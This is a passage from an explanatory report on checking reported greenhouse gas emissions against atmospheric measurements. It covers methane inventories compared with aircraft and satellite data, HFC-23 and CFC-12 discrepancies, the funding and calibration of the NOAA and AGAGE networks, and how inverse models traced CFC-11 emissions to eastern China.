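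Newer emission factors of the same kind would not have corrected EPA's low inventory. The team rebuilt the production part of the inventory with newer measurements of individual components, and the total came within about 10% of EPA's. This fits the team's view that the factors miss malfunctions. An earlier helicopter survey with infrared cameras had covered about 8,000 production sites and found large plumes at some 4% of them. Nine-tenths of the plumes came from the hatches and vents of storage tanks. None came from gas-driven control valves or ordinary equipment leaks, the two largest categories in EPA's inventory. The cameras could not see small leaks, so this doesn't mean those sources emitted little, but it does show that the biggest releases came from elsewhere.

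The way researchers got access to the sites may have made things worse. They need the operator's permission to measure a valve, and operators with well-kept sites are probably more willing to give it. Staff may also be more careful on the day of the measurement. An inventory based on these measurements could therefore understate emissions even if nobody at EPA or the companies wrote down a false number.

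Daytime sampling might bias the outside estimates in the other direction, if operators do the work that vents gas mostly during the day. Alvarez and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain the gap, and their facility data at least provide a second way to reach the same answer.

### Five times higher, or 50% higher

Later surveys found gaps of very different sizes. *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production using MethaneAIR measurements* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 flights made between June and October 2023 over parts of 12 oil and gas basins that together account for 70% of onshore production in the 48 contiguous states. MethaneAIR, an instrument that maps methane from the sunlight the gas absorbs, was carried on a converted business jet at about 12 km and surveyed some 10,000 square kilometres in two hours on each flight. Estimated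 methane emissions totalled 8.9 Tg a year, with a range of 7.8 to 10.

Cattle, landfills and coal mines in the same areas also emit methane, and the aircraft measured that too. The team subtracted it in two parts:

oil and gas = total measured − published estimates for other sources − large plumes that MethaneAIR traced to other sources.

This left about 7.9 Tg for oil and gas, compared with 1.6 Tg in the EPA inventory for the same areas.

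The subtraction could err either way. A landfill plume that appears both in the published estimates and among the measured plumes is subtracted twice, which makes the oil and gas figure too low. But many of the published estimates rely on inventories, which other research has found understate landfill emissions, so the team may have subtracted too little. This hardly matters for the total. Other sources account for about 1 Tg, and if the real amount were twice that, oil and gas would still emit 6.9 Tg, or 4.3 times the EPA figure. It matters more in basins where other sources make up a larger share of the methane. They made up less than 5% in the Permian, the large oil basin of west Texas and New Mexico, but more than 35% in the Barnett in Texas. Measured oil and gas emissions in the Barnett were only 1.3 times EPA's, so a modest error in the estimates for cattle and landfills could account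 for the whole difference.

MethaneSAT, a satellite with similar instruments, collected data for about a year before its operators lost contact with it in June 2025. According to the MethaneSAT summary released in February 2026, the satellite observed 45 regions that together account for half of the world's onshore oil and gas production. The table compares its results with the American ones.

| Where and when | Observed | Inventory | Observed ÷ inventory |
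|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US oil and gas supply chain, 2015 | 13 Tg a year | 8.1 Tg a year | 1.6 |
| Surveyed parts of 12 US basins, 2023 | 7.9 Tg a year | 1.6 Tg a year (for 2020) | about 5 |
| 45 regions worldwide, 2024–2025 | not given as a total | not given as a total | 1.5 |
| Those where gas supplies at least 20% of the energy produced | not given as a total | not given as a total | 3 |
| Those where gas supplies less than 20% | not given as a total | not given as a total | 0.7 |

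The two rows have different denominators, so the second is not evidence that American reporting had become three times worse since the first. EPA's national figure for onshore oil and gas was about 7.7 Tg, but its map of those emissions places only 1.6 Tg inside the areas that MethaneAIR surveyed. It places the other 6.1 Tg outside them, where companies produce just 30% of the oil and gas. EPA's figures imply that the surveyed areas lose 0.4% of their gas and everywhere else loses 3.6%.

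MacKay and colleagues suspect the emission factors. If two fields produce the same amount of gas, one from 100 modern wells and the other from 2,000 old ones, an inventory that assigns every well the same emissions will attribute twenty times as much methane to the old field. If the modern wells, which each handle far more gas, also leak more, the inventory will be much too low for the modern field and may be too high for the old one.

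A rough estimate of the national total depends on what the unsurveyed areas emit. If EPA is right about them, the total is 7.9 + 6.1 = 14.0 Tg, or 1.8 times the inventory. If they instead lose 1.6% of their gas, the average that MethaneAIR found, they emit only about 2.7 Tg, and the ratio falls to 1.4. If they all resemble the Uinta and Piceance basins in the mountain West, which have many old wells and lost more than 7%, the ratio would be about 2.6. None of these assumptions gives a ratio close to five. The first two ratios fall on either side of the 1.6 that Alvarez and colleagues found for 2015.

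The same arithmetic helps with MethaneSAT. If its three ratios all compare totals, and the gas-richer regions account for a share s of the methane in the inventories, then

3s + 0.7(1 − s) = 1.5,

which gives s ≈ 0.35. About a third of the methane in the inventories belongs to regions that emit three times as much as expected, and two-thirds to regions that emit less than expected. The overall excess of 50% describes neither group. "Gas-richer" is also a generous label, since a basin qualifies if four-fifths of its energy comes from oil.

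Those oil regions with 30% less methane than expected help show what kind of error is involved. A company or government that wanted to hide methane would have no reason to overstate it in places where oil dominates. Applying average factors to fields that are not average would likely produce errors in both directions.

The MethaneSAT figures need more caution than the aircraft ones. In Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*, Rob Jackson, a Stanford University earth scientist who took no part in the work, pointed out that the summary had not been peer reviewed and gave each basin's emission intensity (methane emitted as a share of gas sold) as a single figure without a range. He also thought it fitted more than a decade of research. The peer-reviewed paper *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins* (Benmergui,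 Knapp and colleagues, 2026), which followed in May, reports substantial underestimation in six major basins.

A larger reservation is that one of the two sources MethaneSAT compared with its measurements is not a self-report. Alongside EPA's inventory, it used the Emissions Database for Global Atmospheric Research, which European Commission scientists compile for every country by a common method. When the satellite finds three times as much methane over an Algerian gas field as the database lists, that shows the scientists' estimate is off. To learn whether the Algerian government has reported anything false, somebody would have to look up what it reported.

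For methane, then, the main concern is the first premise. Many American fields plainly have far more methane over them than EPA's map implies. But the United States is accountable to other countries for its national total, and the map is one way of dividing that total by location. The fivefold gap is strong evidence that the map is wrong, but it suggests a considerably smaller error in the total.

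The survey also compared 2023 measurements with 2020 estimates, and scaled up two-hour daytime flights to a full year. Some basins had only one flight. MacKay and colleagues argue that emissions are unlikely to have changed enough in three years to explain gaps of this size. That is reasonable for the total, but a single flight over a basin could easily have coincided with unusually high or low emissions.

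### HFC-23 and CFC-12

The reported cuts in HFC-23 emissions were specific enough to test. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, and chemical plants can burn it instead of venting it. From 2015, China and India, which made about three-quarters of the world's HCFC-22, had programmes under which their plants were to burn it. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that the reported measures should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Measurements of the air showed that emissions instead rose to 15.9 ± 0.9 Gg in 2018, the highest level on record.

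Two of the doubts about CFC-11 barely apply to HFC-23. It has few uses, so no large amount is stored in building walls. It also lasts over 200 years in the atmosphere, so the emissions estimate is much less sensitive to errors in the lifetime. One part per trillion of HFC-23 weighs about 12.4 Gg, and the air contained a little over 30 ppt in 2018, or about 385 Gg. With a lifetime of 228 years, the atmosphere destroys 385 ÷ 228 ≈ 1.7 Gg a year. An error of a fifth in the lifetime would change the emissions estimate by less than half a gigagram a year.

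The measurements contradict a combination of reports. The expected emissions depend on how much HCFC-22 the factories made, how much HFC-23 they produced as a by-product and how much of that HFC-23 they burned. Stanley and colleagues therefore suggested that either plants had destroyed less HFC-23 than they claimed or somebody was making a lot of HCFC-22 without reporting it. A different party would be responsible for the false report in each case, and air samples from around the globe cannot show which explanation is right.

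Small errors also grow when emissions are calculated by subtraction. Suppose a country's factories report generating 100 tonnes of HFC-23 and burning 90, which leaves 10 tonnes emitted. If they really generated 130 tonnes and burned 90, they emitted 40. Generation was 30% higher than reported, but emissions were four times the reported amount. A factory that estimates its by-product with a standard percentage instead of metering it could make this mistake in good faith.

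In a later study, *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, Adam, Western and colleagues (2024) found that emissions had fallen from about 17 Gg in 2019 to 14 Gg in 2023 but were still about five times what countries reported. They also considered whether HFC-23 from processes other than HCFC-22 production could explain the difference without false reporting. They judged that it could account for only a minor part, although they were very unsure of the amount.

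CFC-12, once commonly used in fridges and car air conditioners, has the largest ratio of these gases but probably the weakest evidence of a false report. Russell (2024), an editor at *Geophysical Research Letters*, summarises a study in which Ma and colleagues used air samples to estimate emissions for 2011–2020. The observed emissions were more than eight times those in earlier inventories. Ma and colleagues traced 28% of the global total to China but could not trace 63%.

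But for a banned gas, those inventories are mostly estimates of leakage from the bank, not declarations of production. If the analysts underestimated how much CFC-12 survived in old equipment, or how fast it was escaping, their emissions estimates could be eight times too low without any illegal production. The bank explanation only has to account for CFC-12 emissions that were higher than expected, whereas for CFC-11 it had to account for a sudden rise in one region from a limited supply of gas.

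A long series of measurements could narrow this down. Suppose an inventory assumes that 2% of the bank leaks each year, but the true rate is eight times that, or 16%. With no new production, the bank would lose about four-fifths of its contents in ten years, and emissions would fall by the same proportion. If emissions held steady over the decade, fast leakage from the supposed bank could not explain them. The bank would have to be much larger, or somebody would have to be refilling it.

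### Company filings in the United States

The methane figures so far come from EPA's national inventory. Companies file separate reports under EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, one for each large facility or, for oil and gas wells, one for a whole basin. The two are connected, since EPA used data from about 8,200 emitters to compile the inventory, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. But their claims differ, and showing that the inventory is too low does not show that any particular company misreported.

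Part of the reason is that EPA prescribes how companies calculate many of their emissions. An operator that counts its valves correctly and multiplies by the official factor has followed the instructions, however much the valves leak. If the filing means only that the official method gives this figure, methane measured in the air does not contradict it.

Brief observations also make an annual report hard to contradict. MethaneAIR can locate individual sources that release more than about 200 kg an hour. A source releasing 200 kg an hour would emit 1,752 tonnes if it ran all year, but 0.4 tonnes if it ran only during a two-hour flight. A company could truthfully report anything between those figures, and only repeated visits would show which was closer to the true total.

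These filings may soon stop. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 source categories and to suspend it until 2034 for nine segments of the oil and gas industry, including production and processing. EPA estimated that this would save $303 million a year, mostly for oil and gas companies. A federal charge on methane emissions is also due to begin in 2034, so these companies would resume reporting just as higher reported emissions started to cost them money. One of the 46 categories is HCFC-22 production and HFC-23 destruction, whose filings are the American counterpart of the reports that turned out so unreliable worldwide.

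EPA has not yet made the proposal final, and the duty to report remains in force, but the reports for 2025 are not yet due. EPA first moved the deadline from March to October 2026, in *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). On 14 October it postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, according to the National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*. EPA said it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and that its electronic filing system was not ready. Two environmental groups sued over the delay eight days later. Colorado, which had relied on the federal system for its own programme, made its own forms and kept its October deadline.

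EPA failed to release the national greenhouse gas inventory two years in a row, and a centre at the University of Maryland produced a substitute (Lyon 2026, *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas Inventory*). Researchers can compare aircraft and satellite measurements with the substitute, and may well find that it is too low. But they would only be correcting an academic estimate, because the government has given no figure for those years that they could contradict.

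## Observers that the reporter does not fund or control

An observer is usually called independent if someone other than the reporter pays for its work. It also needs instruments, somewhere to put them, reference gases to calibrate them and the freedom to publish, and the reporter may control some of these even if it doesn't fund the work. It helps if a second group can repeat the result with its own equipment.

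Suppose Norland's ministry pays a foreign university to measure the gas from its chillers. If the stations are across the border and the university can publish without the ministry's permission, the ministry can do little about an unwelcome result except stop paying. Now suppose a foreign foundation pays, but the stations are on ministry land and the contract requires ministry approval for every paper. The ministry can then block publication of an unwelcome result even though it doesn't fund the work.

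An observer can also be independent of one reporter but not of another. NOAA is independent of Chinese factories, but it belongs to the same government as EPA, which compiles the American methane inventory.

### Two networks older than the treaty

Scientists set up both networks behind the CFC-11 finding about a decade before the Montreal Protocol, so neither began as a way to catch cheats. NOAA's flask programme started in 1977 with five remote sites, in Alaska, Colorado, Hawaii and American Samoa and at the South Pole. According to *HATS Flask Sampling Program*, NOAA's laboratory in Boulder at first analysed the samples only for nitrous oxide and two CFCs. By 2015 staff were filling flasks at 16 sites, one of them on a mountain in western China.

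The other network is the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment, or AGAGE. *History of chemically and radiatively important atmospheric gases* (Prinn, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) traces it to the Atmospheric Lifetime Experiment of 1978. That experiment measured five gases four times a day at four stations to find out how long the gases last in the atmosphere. By 2018 AGAGE had 13 stations measuring more than 50 gases, many about 20 times a day.

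NOAA's weekly flasks of clean air track the global background well. AGAGE's automatic instruments measure both clean and polluted air, so they also record the short peaks that arrive when the wind has crossed an industrial region.

The table shows how the parts of independence varied between stations, as of 2018 for AGAGE and 2015 for NOAA.

| | NOAA's flask sites | Five AGAGE stations in Ireland, California, Barbados, Samoa and Tasmania | Gosan, South Korea | Hateruma, Japan | Shangdianzi, China |
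|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main funder | US government | NASA, with help from Britain, Australia and NOAA | South Korean education ministry | Japanese environment ministry and a national institute | China Meteorological Administration |
| Start of record | 1977 | 1978–79, though two stations have moved | 2007 | 2004 | 2010, with a gap |
| Calibration | NOAA's own standards | Scripps Institution of Oceanography, California | Scripps | Its own standards, compared with AGAGE's | Scripps |
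| Data | Posted online | Individual measurements online | Monthly averages online | On request | On request |

### Money from the chemical industry

The companies that made CFCs helped pay for the first of these AGAGE measurements. MIT's *Monitoring the atmosphere, changing the world* (2018), an article for the network's fortieth anniversary, attributes the early support to a chemical industry that expected bans and wanted to have replacements ready. The producers had been funding research together since 1972. A document published by the UN's environment programme (UNEP, 1985) describes how 15 companies set up a joint programme under their trade association, directed by a panel on which each supporting company had one vote. The money for the measurements probably came through this programme.

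The results went against the funders' interests. Within three years of setting up the stations, the scientists had concluded that most of the ozone-depleting gases end up in the stratosphere, where they destroy ozone. NASA later took over as the main funder.

So an unwelcome finding does not strictly require independent funding. But these companies had less reason to suppress one than it may seem. They were paying to learn a property of a gas at a time when no treaty limited what they could make, so no result could have exposed a violation. Some of them also stood to profit from selling replacements. And NOAA was already measuring CFC-11, so suppressing one set of measurements would not have kept the gas's behaviour secret for long.

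The producers had more influence through their data. The early researchers worked out lifetimes by combining their measurements with industry figures for emissions. Those figures depended on production, and the accountants Alexander Grant & Company compiled production totals for the trade association from the companies' own returns. The equation from the CFC-11 calculation, rearranged, shows how much this could matter:

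lifetime = burden ÷ (emissions − change in burden)

Suppose the air holds 4,000 Gg of a gas, and the amount grows by 200 Gg a year. If emissions are 280 Gg a year, the atmosphere must be destroying 80 Gg a year, which gives the gas a lifetime of 50 years (4,000/80). If producers overstate emissions by 10%, the apparent lifetime falls to 37 years, and if they understate them by 10%, it rises to 77. A producer who wanted the gas to look short-lived, and therefore less harmful, would have a reason to overstate emissions.

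There is no sign that anyone did this. But an observer with its own money and instruments can still depend on the reporter for one number in its calculation, and someone who checks only who paid for the study would miss that dependence.

A reporter may therefore be able to fund an observer without compromising the result, if it cannot control publication or prevent others from measuring. But the reporter can still withdraw the money, which matters a great deal when the observer is useful mainly for its unbroken record of measurements.

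### Calibration and second opinions

An instrument at a station compares the air with gas from a tank whose composition is known, so a change in the tank's gas also changes the record. At 230 ppt of CFC-11, a drift of 0.5% a year in that gas would create a false trend of 1.15 ppt a year, about as large as the slowdown that Montzka's team reported. A constant error matters less because it changes every year's figure by the same proportion and hardly affects the trend.

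Chemists at Scripps make AGAGE's primary standards by weighing out tiny amounts of each gas and diluting them in clean air. They compare the standards with a set of reference tanks, then use the reference tanks to calibrate the tanks they send to the stations. Between 1993 and 2016 they completed seven rounds of new primary standards.

Prinn and colleagues favor keeping two independent sets of calibration standards over the single central laboratory that some researchers have proposed. Comparing the two sets often makes it easier to notice when one drifts. NOAA and AGAGE share a site in American Samoa, where they can measure the same air. Across five shared sites, the ratio of NOAA's methane figures to AGAGE's was 1.0001 ± 0.0007. AGAGE's values are significantly higher, however, for dichloromethane, the solvent that peaked alongside CFC-11 at Mauna Loa. This difference does not undermine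 the Mauna Loa evidence, which depended on the two gases rising together rather than on the exact amount of either.

AGAGE's stations also recorded the growing difference between the hemispheres. They use separate standards from Scripps, so an error in NOAA's shared reference gases is a less likely explanation for the difference.

Other measurements are less independent of NOAA. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, NOAA supplies calibration standards to laboratories around the world. AGAGE itself has used NOAA's scale for a few gases. Shared standards make results easier to compare, but laboratories could also agree because they share the same error.

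A second group can also correct an accusation. As countries phased out the solvent methyl chloroform in the 1990s, reported emissions looked too low to explain the measurements, and one research team attributed much of the gap to unreported emissions in Europe. Other scientists checked this with AGAGE data from Ireland and the Swiss Alps. They found that European emissions had dropped from about 60 Gg a year in the mid-1990s to 0.3 Gg in 2000–2003 according to the Irish data, or 3.4 Gg according to the Swiss. Both figures were above what consumption data implied, so the accusation was partly right, but they were well below the first team's estimate for 2000. The tenfold difference between the two stations' estimates is a reason not to rely on only one station.

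### Stations across the water

Investigators traced the new CFC-11 emissions to eastern China using measurements from two stations, one at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and one on Hateruma, a small island in the far south of Japan. Wind carries air from China to both stations. China's government does not fund them or control what they publish, so investigators did not need its permission to measure the gas.

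China has its own AGAGE station at Shangdianzi, and its scientists are among Prinn's co-authors. Nothing suggests that they withheld measurements. But if Shangdianzi had been the only station nearby, the evidence about Chinese emissions would have come from a Chinese government agency, and sceptics would have had to trust that agency if it reported a negative result.

The data from Gosan and Hateruma were less open than those from some other stations. In 2018, AGAGE's public website offered only monthly averages for Gosan, and anyone who wanted data from Hateruma had to contact a scientist there. Monthly averages combine polluted and clean hours, so they are of little use for tracing emissions to a region. An outsider using downloaded data could redo the global calculation more easily than the regional one.

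Many places have no such station downwind. NOAA's 2015 list of flask sites and AGAGE's 2018 list of main stations include none in South America, India or Russia, and only one on the African mainland, in Rwanda. The networks chose most of their sites for clean background air, so the sites tend to be far from factories.

This limited what investigators could conclude about CFC-11. The rise in emissions from eastern China explains only about half of the global rise that Montzka's team reported. The rest may have come from a region that no station monitored, or changes in atmospheric circulation may have made the global rise look larger than it was.

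Emissions from a country in one of these gaps can still add to the global total, but observers would have trouble tracing them to that country. Satellites can partly fill the gaps for methane. Researchers combined data from a Japanese satellite, instruments on a passenger aircraft and ground stations to estimate India's methane emissions, and concluded that India had reported them accurately.

### Why the record had to start before 2012

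If CFC-11 measurements had begun in 2013, they would have shown the gas declining every year, much as the treaty's supporters hoped. Only a comparison with the previous decade showed that it was declining too slowly. The regional evidence also depended on earlier measurements, which Gosan could provide because it had been running for about five years when emissions began to rise. If it had opened in 2013, it could have shown that eastern China emitted a surprising amount of CFC-11, but not that emissions had increased.

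Keeping a record comparable for decades takes work, because instruments age and scientists revise calibration scales. By 2009 one of NOAA's mass spectrometers had run for 18 years and was giving poorer results, so NOAA replaced it. If NOAA had relied on that instrument alone, a sceptic might have blamed the slowdown on the replacement. AGAGE runs old and new instruments side by side for at least several months before it switches. It also keeps the raw output so that its scientists can recalculate the whole series when they revise a calibration scale.

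Even with these records, the slowdown was not reported in print until 2018, about six years after it began. The regional study followed in 2019. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since one or two unusual years could have been chance. Research practices also contributed. AGAGE generally releases data 12 to 18 months after collecting them, and Prinn and colleagues describe the network as a research effort without a strict timetable, rather than an operational service. Montzka's paper was published about half a year after it was submitted.

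NOAA regularly posted its CFC-11 results online, so an attentive reader could probably have plotted the slowdown in the gas's decline before 2018. But nobody was responsible for checking the measurements against the treaty every year and raising an alarm. A compliance agency with the same instruments might have been faster, though it would also have had to decide how many false alarms to tolerate.

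### Four kinds of methane observer

Methane has a wider range of observers. Governments run satellites such as Japan's GOSAT and Europe's Sentinel-5P, and anyone can download their data. The governments don't need oil companies' consent to collect it, and years of measurements make changes easier to see. But each pixel covers several kilometres, so the satellites are better at estimating regional emissions or finding very large leaks than at distinguishing individual wells.

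MethaneSAT belonged to a subsidiary of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group. Neither the oil industry nor the US government controlled the satellite, but the group campaigns for tighter control of methane and has a stake in the satellite's findings. Peer review and published data are the obvious protection against bias, as they would be if an oil company owned the satellite.

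MethaneSAT was lost in June 2025 after collecting only about a year of data. That can be enough to contradict a reported annual total, but not to establish whether emissions are falling. If a government near one of the surveyed gas fields now promises a 30% cut, the satellite's data can serve as a baseline, but somebody else will have to measure later emissions. MethaneAIR can revisit some of the same places by aircraft, but it covers far less ground.

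Commercial operators such as the Canadian company GHGSat can attribute plumes to individual facilities. They sell this service to governments and to oil and gas companies that want to find their own leaks. When the emitter is the customer, it may well decide whether anyone else sees the result. If it quietly finds and repairs a leak, the repair is useful, but nobody has checked the company's emissions report. The seller also has a commercial reason not to embarrass its customers.

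In a fourth arrangement, researchers measure emissions with the industry's cooperation. Companies can let them inspect individual valves and tanks, which satellites cannot do, and tell them what the equipment was doing at the time. But the sites measured are likely to be better kept than most, as with the measurements behind EPA's emission factors. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the sites themselves and by agreeing with the companies in advance that they may publish whatever they find. Measuring from a public road downwind provides less detail but gives the operator less control.

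Observers who measure closer to the equipment tend to need more cooperation from the company that owns it. Measurements made with that cooperation are useful for learning why equipment leaks, while more distant ones are useful for checking whether the reported total is plausible.

### One government behind both networks

NOAA and AGAGE can check each other's measurements, but both get much of their money from the US government. NASA grants have supported five AGAGE stations, the calibration work at Scripps and the modelling at MIT. South Korea funds the Gosan station, but its calibration tanks come from Scripps. A cut in US funding could therefore weaken both networks at once, and Gosan too.

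For the 2026 fiscal year, the Trump administration asked Congress to abolish NOAA's research office. Axios' *New NOAA document spells out further deep Trump cuts* (2025) reported that the proposal would have ended all funding for NOAA's climate, weather and ocean laboratories. A list from Senator Cantwell's office (2025) included the Global Monitoring Laboratory, which runs the flask network.

Congress refused, and the law it passed in January 2026 kept the research office but gave it nearly 10% less than its estimated 2025 funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). The cut to research was somewhat smaller than that, because Congress also moved some of the office's programmes to the National Weather Service.

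Money that Congress has approved can still arrive late. In April 2026 a pause in federal grant funding led to furloughs at the Global Monitoring Laboratory, Medill News Service reported, and staff returned after the government released the funds on 16 April. NOAA had also awarded only 229 grants by 2 September, compared with an average of 891 by that date, according to a count by the nonprofit Grant Witness cited in UA.News' *NOAA issued 74% fewer grants in the US* (2026). Most of those grants are unrelated to air sampling, but the furloughs showed that the laboratory's funding can be interrupted too.

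The administration's 2027 budget again proposed to abolish the research office, and would end funding for the measurement network and the Mauna Loa observatory. The House appropriations committee approved a bill that funds the office at 2% below its 2026 level, and directed NOAA in the accompanying report not to close its laboratories. The Senate had not introduced a bill by 28 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). By then, NOAA had just over 11,000 full-time positions across its main accounts, down from more than 12,200 in 2024.

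Congress also largely rejected the cuts proposed for NASA in 2026, according to the University of Washington's *Final FY26 Appropriations Bills Released* (2026). That protected the agency's overall budget, but not necessarily each satellite or each grant to AGAGE. In December 2026 Caltech (2026) announced a centre to turn data from NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory missions, which measure carbon dioxide, into products for scientists, farmers and forest managers. The centre is an encouraging sign for the use of the data, but it does not guarantee money to keep the instruments running.

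## Models that tie an observation to a source

The extra CFC-11 in a flask of air looks the same whether it came from a foam factory in Shandong or a landfill in Japan. Measurements at the Gosan and Hateruma stations can show when the arriving air holds more of the gas than usual. To find the source, researchers have to trace the air's path and divide the excess among the places it passed over. They do this with an inverse model, a calculation that uses wind patterns to work back from measured concentrations to the emissions that best explain them.

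### How an inversion works

Researchers first subtract the background, which is the amount of the gas the air would have held without recent emissions upwind. Background makes up nearly all of the CFC-11 they measure. Hu, Montzka and colleagues (2022), in *Continental-scale contributions to the global CFC-11 emission increase between 2012 and 2017*, found that even the highest readings over the Pacific were only about 3 ppt above background, in air that held well over 200 ppt.

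They then run a transport model, which uses weather records to reconstruct the path of the air. For each sample, Hu and colleagues followed 5,000 imaginary particles backwards in time for 30 days. If many of the particles passed low over Korea, Korean emissions would have had a strong effect on that sample. The model uses these paths to calculate a sensitivity for every region, which is how much the reading should rise for each unit of gas the region emits.

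Measurements alone rarely identify a single pattern of emissions, because many different patterns would produce the same readings. The calculation therefore also needs a prior, which is a starting estimate of emissions with an uncertainty. One of Hu and colleagues' priors distributed a global total of 67 Gg a year mostly according to where people live.

The inverse model then looks for the emissions that agree best with both the readings and the prior. For a single region, it picks the emissions s that make this sum as small as possible:

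(z − h × s)² ÷ r² + (s − p)² ÷ q²

Here z is the reading above background, h is the station's sensitivity to the region, and p is the prior. The reading's error, r, and the prior's error, q, determine how much each counts. A real inversion makes the same calculation for a whole map at once. Hu and colleagues used more than 9,000 readings for 2016–2018 alone.

Suppose that the prior for a region is 6 ± 3 Gg a year, that a station reads 2 units for every gigagram the region emits, and that the reading above background is 26 ± 4. The reading by itself points to emissions of 26 ÷ 2 = 13 Gg, with an error of 4 ÷ 2 = 2. The best fit is an average of 13 and 6, in which each figure has a weight of one over its error squared. That is 1/2² = 0.25 for the measurement and 1/3² ≈ 0.111 for the prior, so the estimate is

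(0.25 × 13 + 0.111 × 6) ÷ (0.25 + 0.111) ≈ 10.8 Gg a year.

The updated estimate has an error of 1 ÷ √(0.25 + 0.111) ≈ 1.7. The measurement moved the estimate more than two-thirds of the way from 6 to 13 and cut its error nearly in half.

Suppose instead that the wind seldom blows from the region to the station, making the station ten times less sensitive. The same emissions then produce a reading of 2.6, still with an error of 4. Taken alone, this reading again implies emissions of 13 Gg, but the error is now 20 Gg, so the measurement has a weight of only 1/20² = 0.0025. The model's estimate is 6.2 ± 3.0 Gg. The region may well be emitting 13 Gg in both cases, but in the second the estimate barely moves from the model's starting assumption.

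A results table would show 6.2 ± 3.0 and 10.8 ± 1.7 in the same format, and a reader could easily take both for measurements. This is most dangerous when researchers take the prior from a country's own report, because an inversion with a poor observation network would return something close to the reported figure and appear to confirm it.

Researchers can test for this by changing the prior and seeing whether the answer follows.

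| Station | Estimate with a prior of 6 ± 3 | Estimate with a prior of 12 ± 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (reading 26 ± 4) | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.7 ± 1.7 |
| Ten times less sensitive (reading 2.6 ± 4) | 6.2 ± 3.0 | 12.0 ± 3.0 |

The test does not detect errors in the transport model. If the station's real sensitivity were 1.5 instead of 2, a reading of 26 would mean emissions of about 17 Gg rather than 13, and estimates from more readings at the same station would have the same error. A second transport model offers some protection if it does not share the error.

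### Eastern China

Rigby and colleagues analysed the measurements from Gosan and Hateruma with four inversion methods, two based on the British Met Office's transport model and two on another, FLEXPART. They found that eastern China emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase centred on Shandong and Hebei, the province that surrounds Beijing. Members of the team wrote in Dialogue Earth that the region's emissions had more than doubled, and that the increase made up at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

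Eastern China's share of the global rise is uncertain largely because the size of that rise is uncertain. If changes in atmospheric circulation caused half of the 13 Gg rise that Montzka's team first reported, eastern China could account for all the rest.

The four methods gave broadly similar estimates, ranging from 5 to 13 Gg a year for the earlier period and from 12 to 20 Gg for the later one, according to Hu and colleagues. But all four used the same measurements, so their agreement cannot reveal an error in the measurements themselves. Another group's measurements in Taiwan provide a better check, and they gave 19 ± 5 Gg a year for eastern China in 2014–2018.

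Rigby's team later checked two other weak points. It replaced a prior that spread emissions evenly over the land with one that followed population, and the results were consistent. It also found that the stations' sensitivity to eastern China had hardly changed between 2008 and 2019, so the rise did not come from the wind blowing more often from China.

The inversion could not locate the emissions more finely than by province. If wind from two neighbouring provinces reached Gosan by the same route, the station might read 2 units for each gigagram emitted in either. A reading of 26 would then suggest that they emitted 13 Gg in total, but it would fit any split between them, so the split in the results would come from the prior. Days when the wind crosses only one of the provinces help to separate their emissions. Several years of data contain many such days for neighbouring provinces, but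 hardly any for two factories 20 kilometres apart.

The resolution of the weather data is also a limit. Hu and colleagues used weather data on a grid of half a degree, or roughly 50 kilometres. They calculated emissions for one-degree squares, but the errors for individual squares were so large that they reported only regional totals.

The label "eastern China" partly reflects where the two stations could detect emissions. Rigby's team left areas with low sensitivity out of its totals, and the remaining part of the country holds about 35% of the population. The stations could have missed a new source far inland.

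### The rest of the rise

Hu and colleagues looked for the missing emissions using measurements taken much further away. They used flask samples of air from two series of research flights over the oceans, flown nearly from pole to pole in 2009–2011 and 2016–2018, along with NOAA's regular measurements.

The average excess over the Pacific grew by only 0.2 to 0.3 ppt between the two series. Measurements of the same flasks by two of NOAA's own instruments differed by up to 0.9%, or about 2 ppt, so the team had to rescale the results to a single instrument before it could compare the two periods.

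It then ran 23 inversions, most of them with deliberately extreme priors. In nine of them, the prior assumed that emissions had risen by 20 Gg a year in one region, and in another nine that they had fallen by as much. The estimates for Asia, North America and Europe barely changed. Those for South America, Africa and Australia followed the prior, much as in the example of the insensitive station.

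The table gives some of the results in gigagrams a year. The narrower range covers the best estimates from the 23 inversions, and the wider range also includes the error within each inversion.

| Region | 2009–2011 | 2016–2018 | Change | Narrower range | Wider range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 24 | 48 | +24 | 18 to 28 | 8 to 39 |
| Temperate eastern Asia | 10 | 14 | +4 | 2 to 8 | −3 to 12 |
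| Temperate western Asia | 6 | 16 | +10 | 6 to 13 | −3 to 24 |
| Tropical Asia | 8 | 18 | +10 | 5 to 14 | −2 to 22 |
| South America | 6 | 9 | +3 | −2 to 11 | −9 to 19 |
| Africa | 10 | 9 | −1 | −6 to 5 | −17 to 15 |

Asia as a whole clearly emitted more, and Hu and colleagues attribute 86% of the global increase to it, but for each part of Asia the wider range includes no change. The inversions also could not rule out some increase in the Southern Hemisphere. A large increase there is unlikely because it would have narrowed the north–south difference in CFC-11, and that difference grew.

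These results are compatible with the Chinese finding, although they attribute only 15% of the global increase to temperate eastern Asia, whereas Rigby and colleagues attributed about half to eastern China. Much of the difference comes from the size of the global increase. The flights happened to coincide with the lowest and highest global emissions of the decade, so the increase between them was 29 Gg a year, with a range of 5 to 56. The rise of 7 Gg a year reported for eastern China would be about a quarter of 29, and it falls within the range for temperate eastern Asia.

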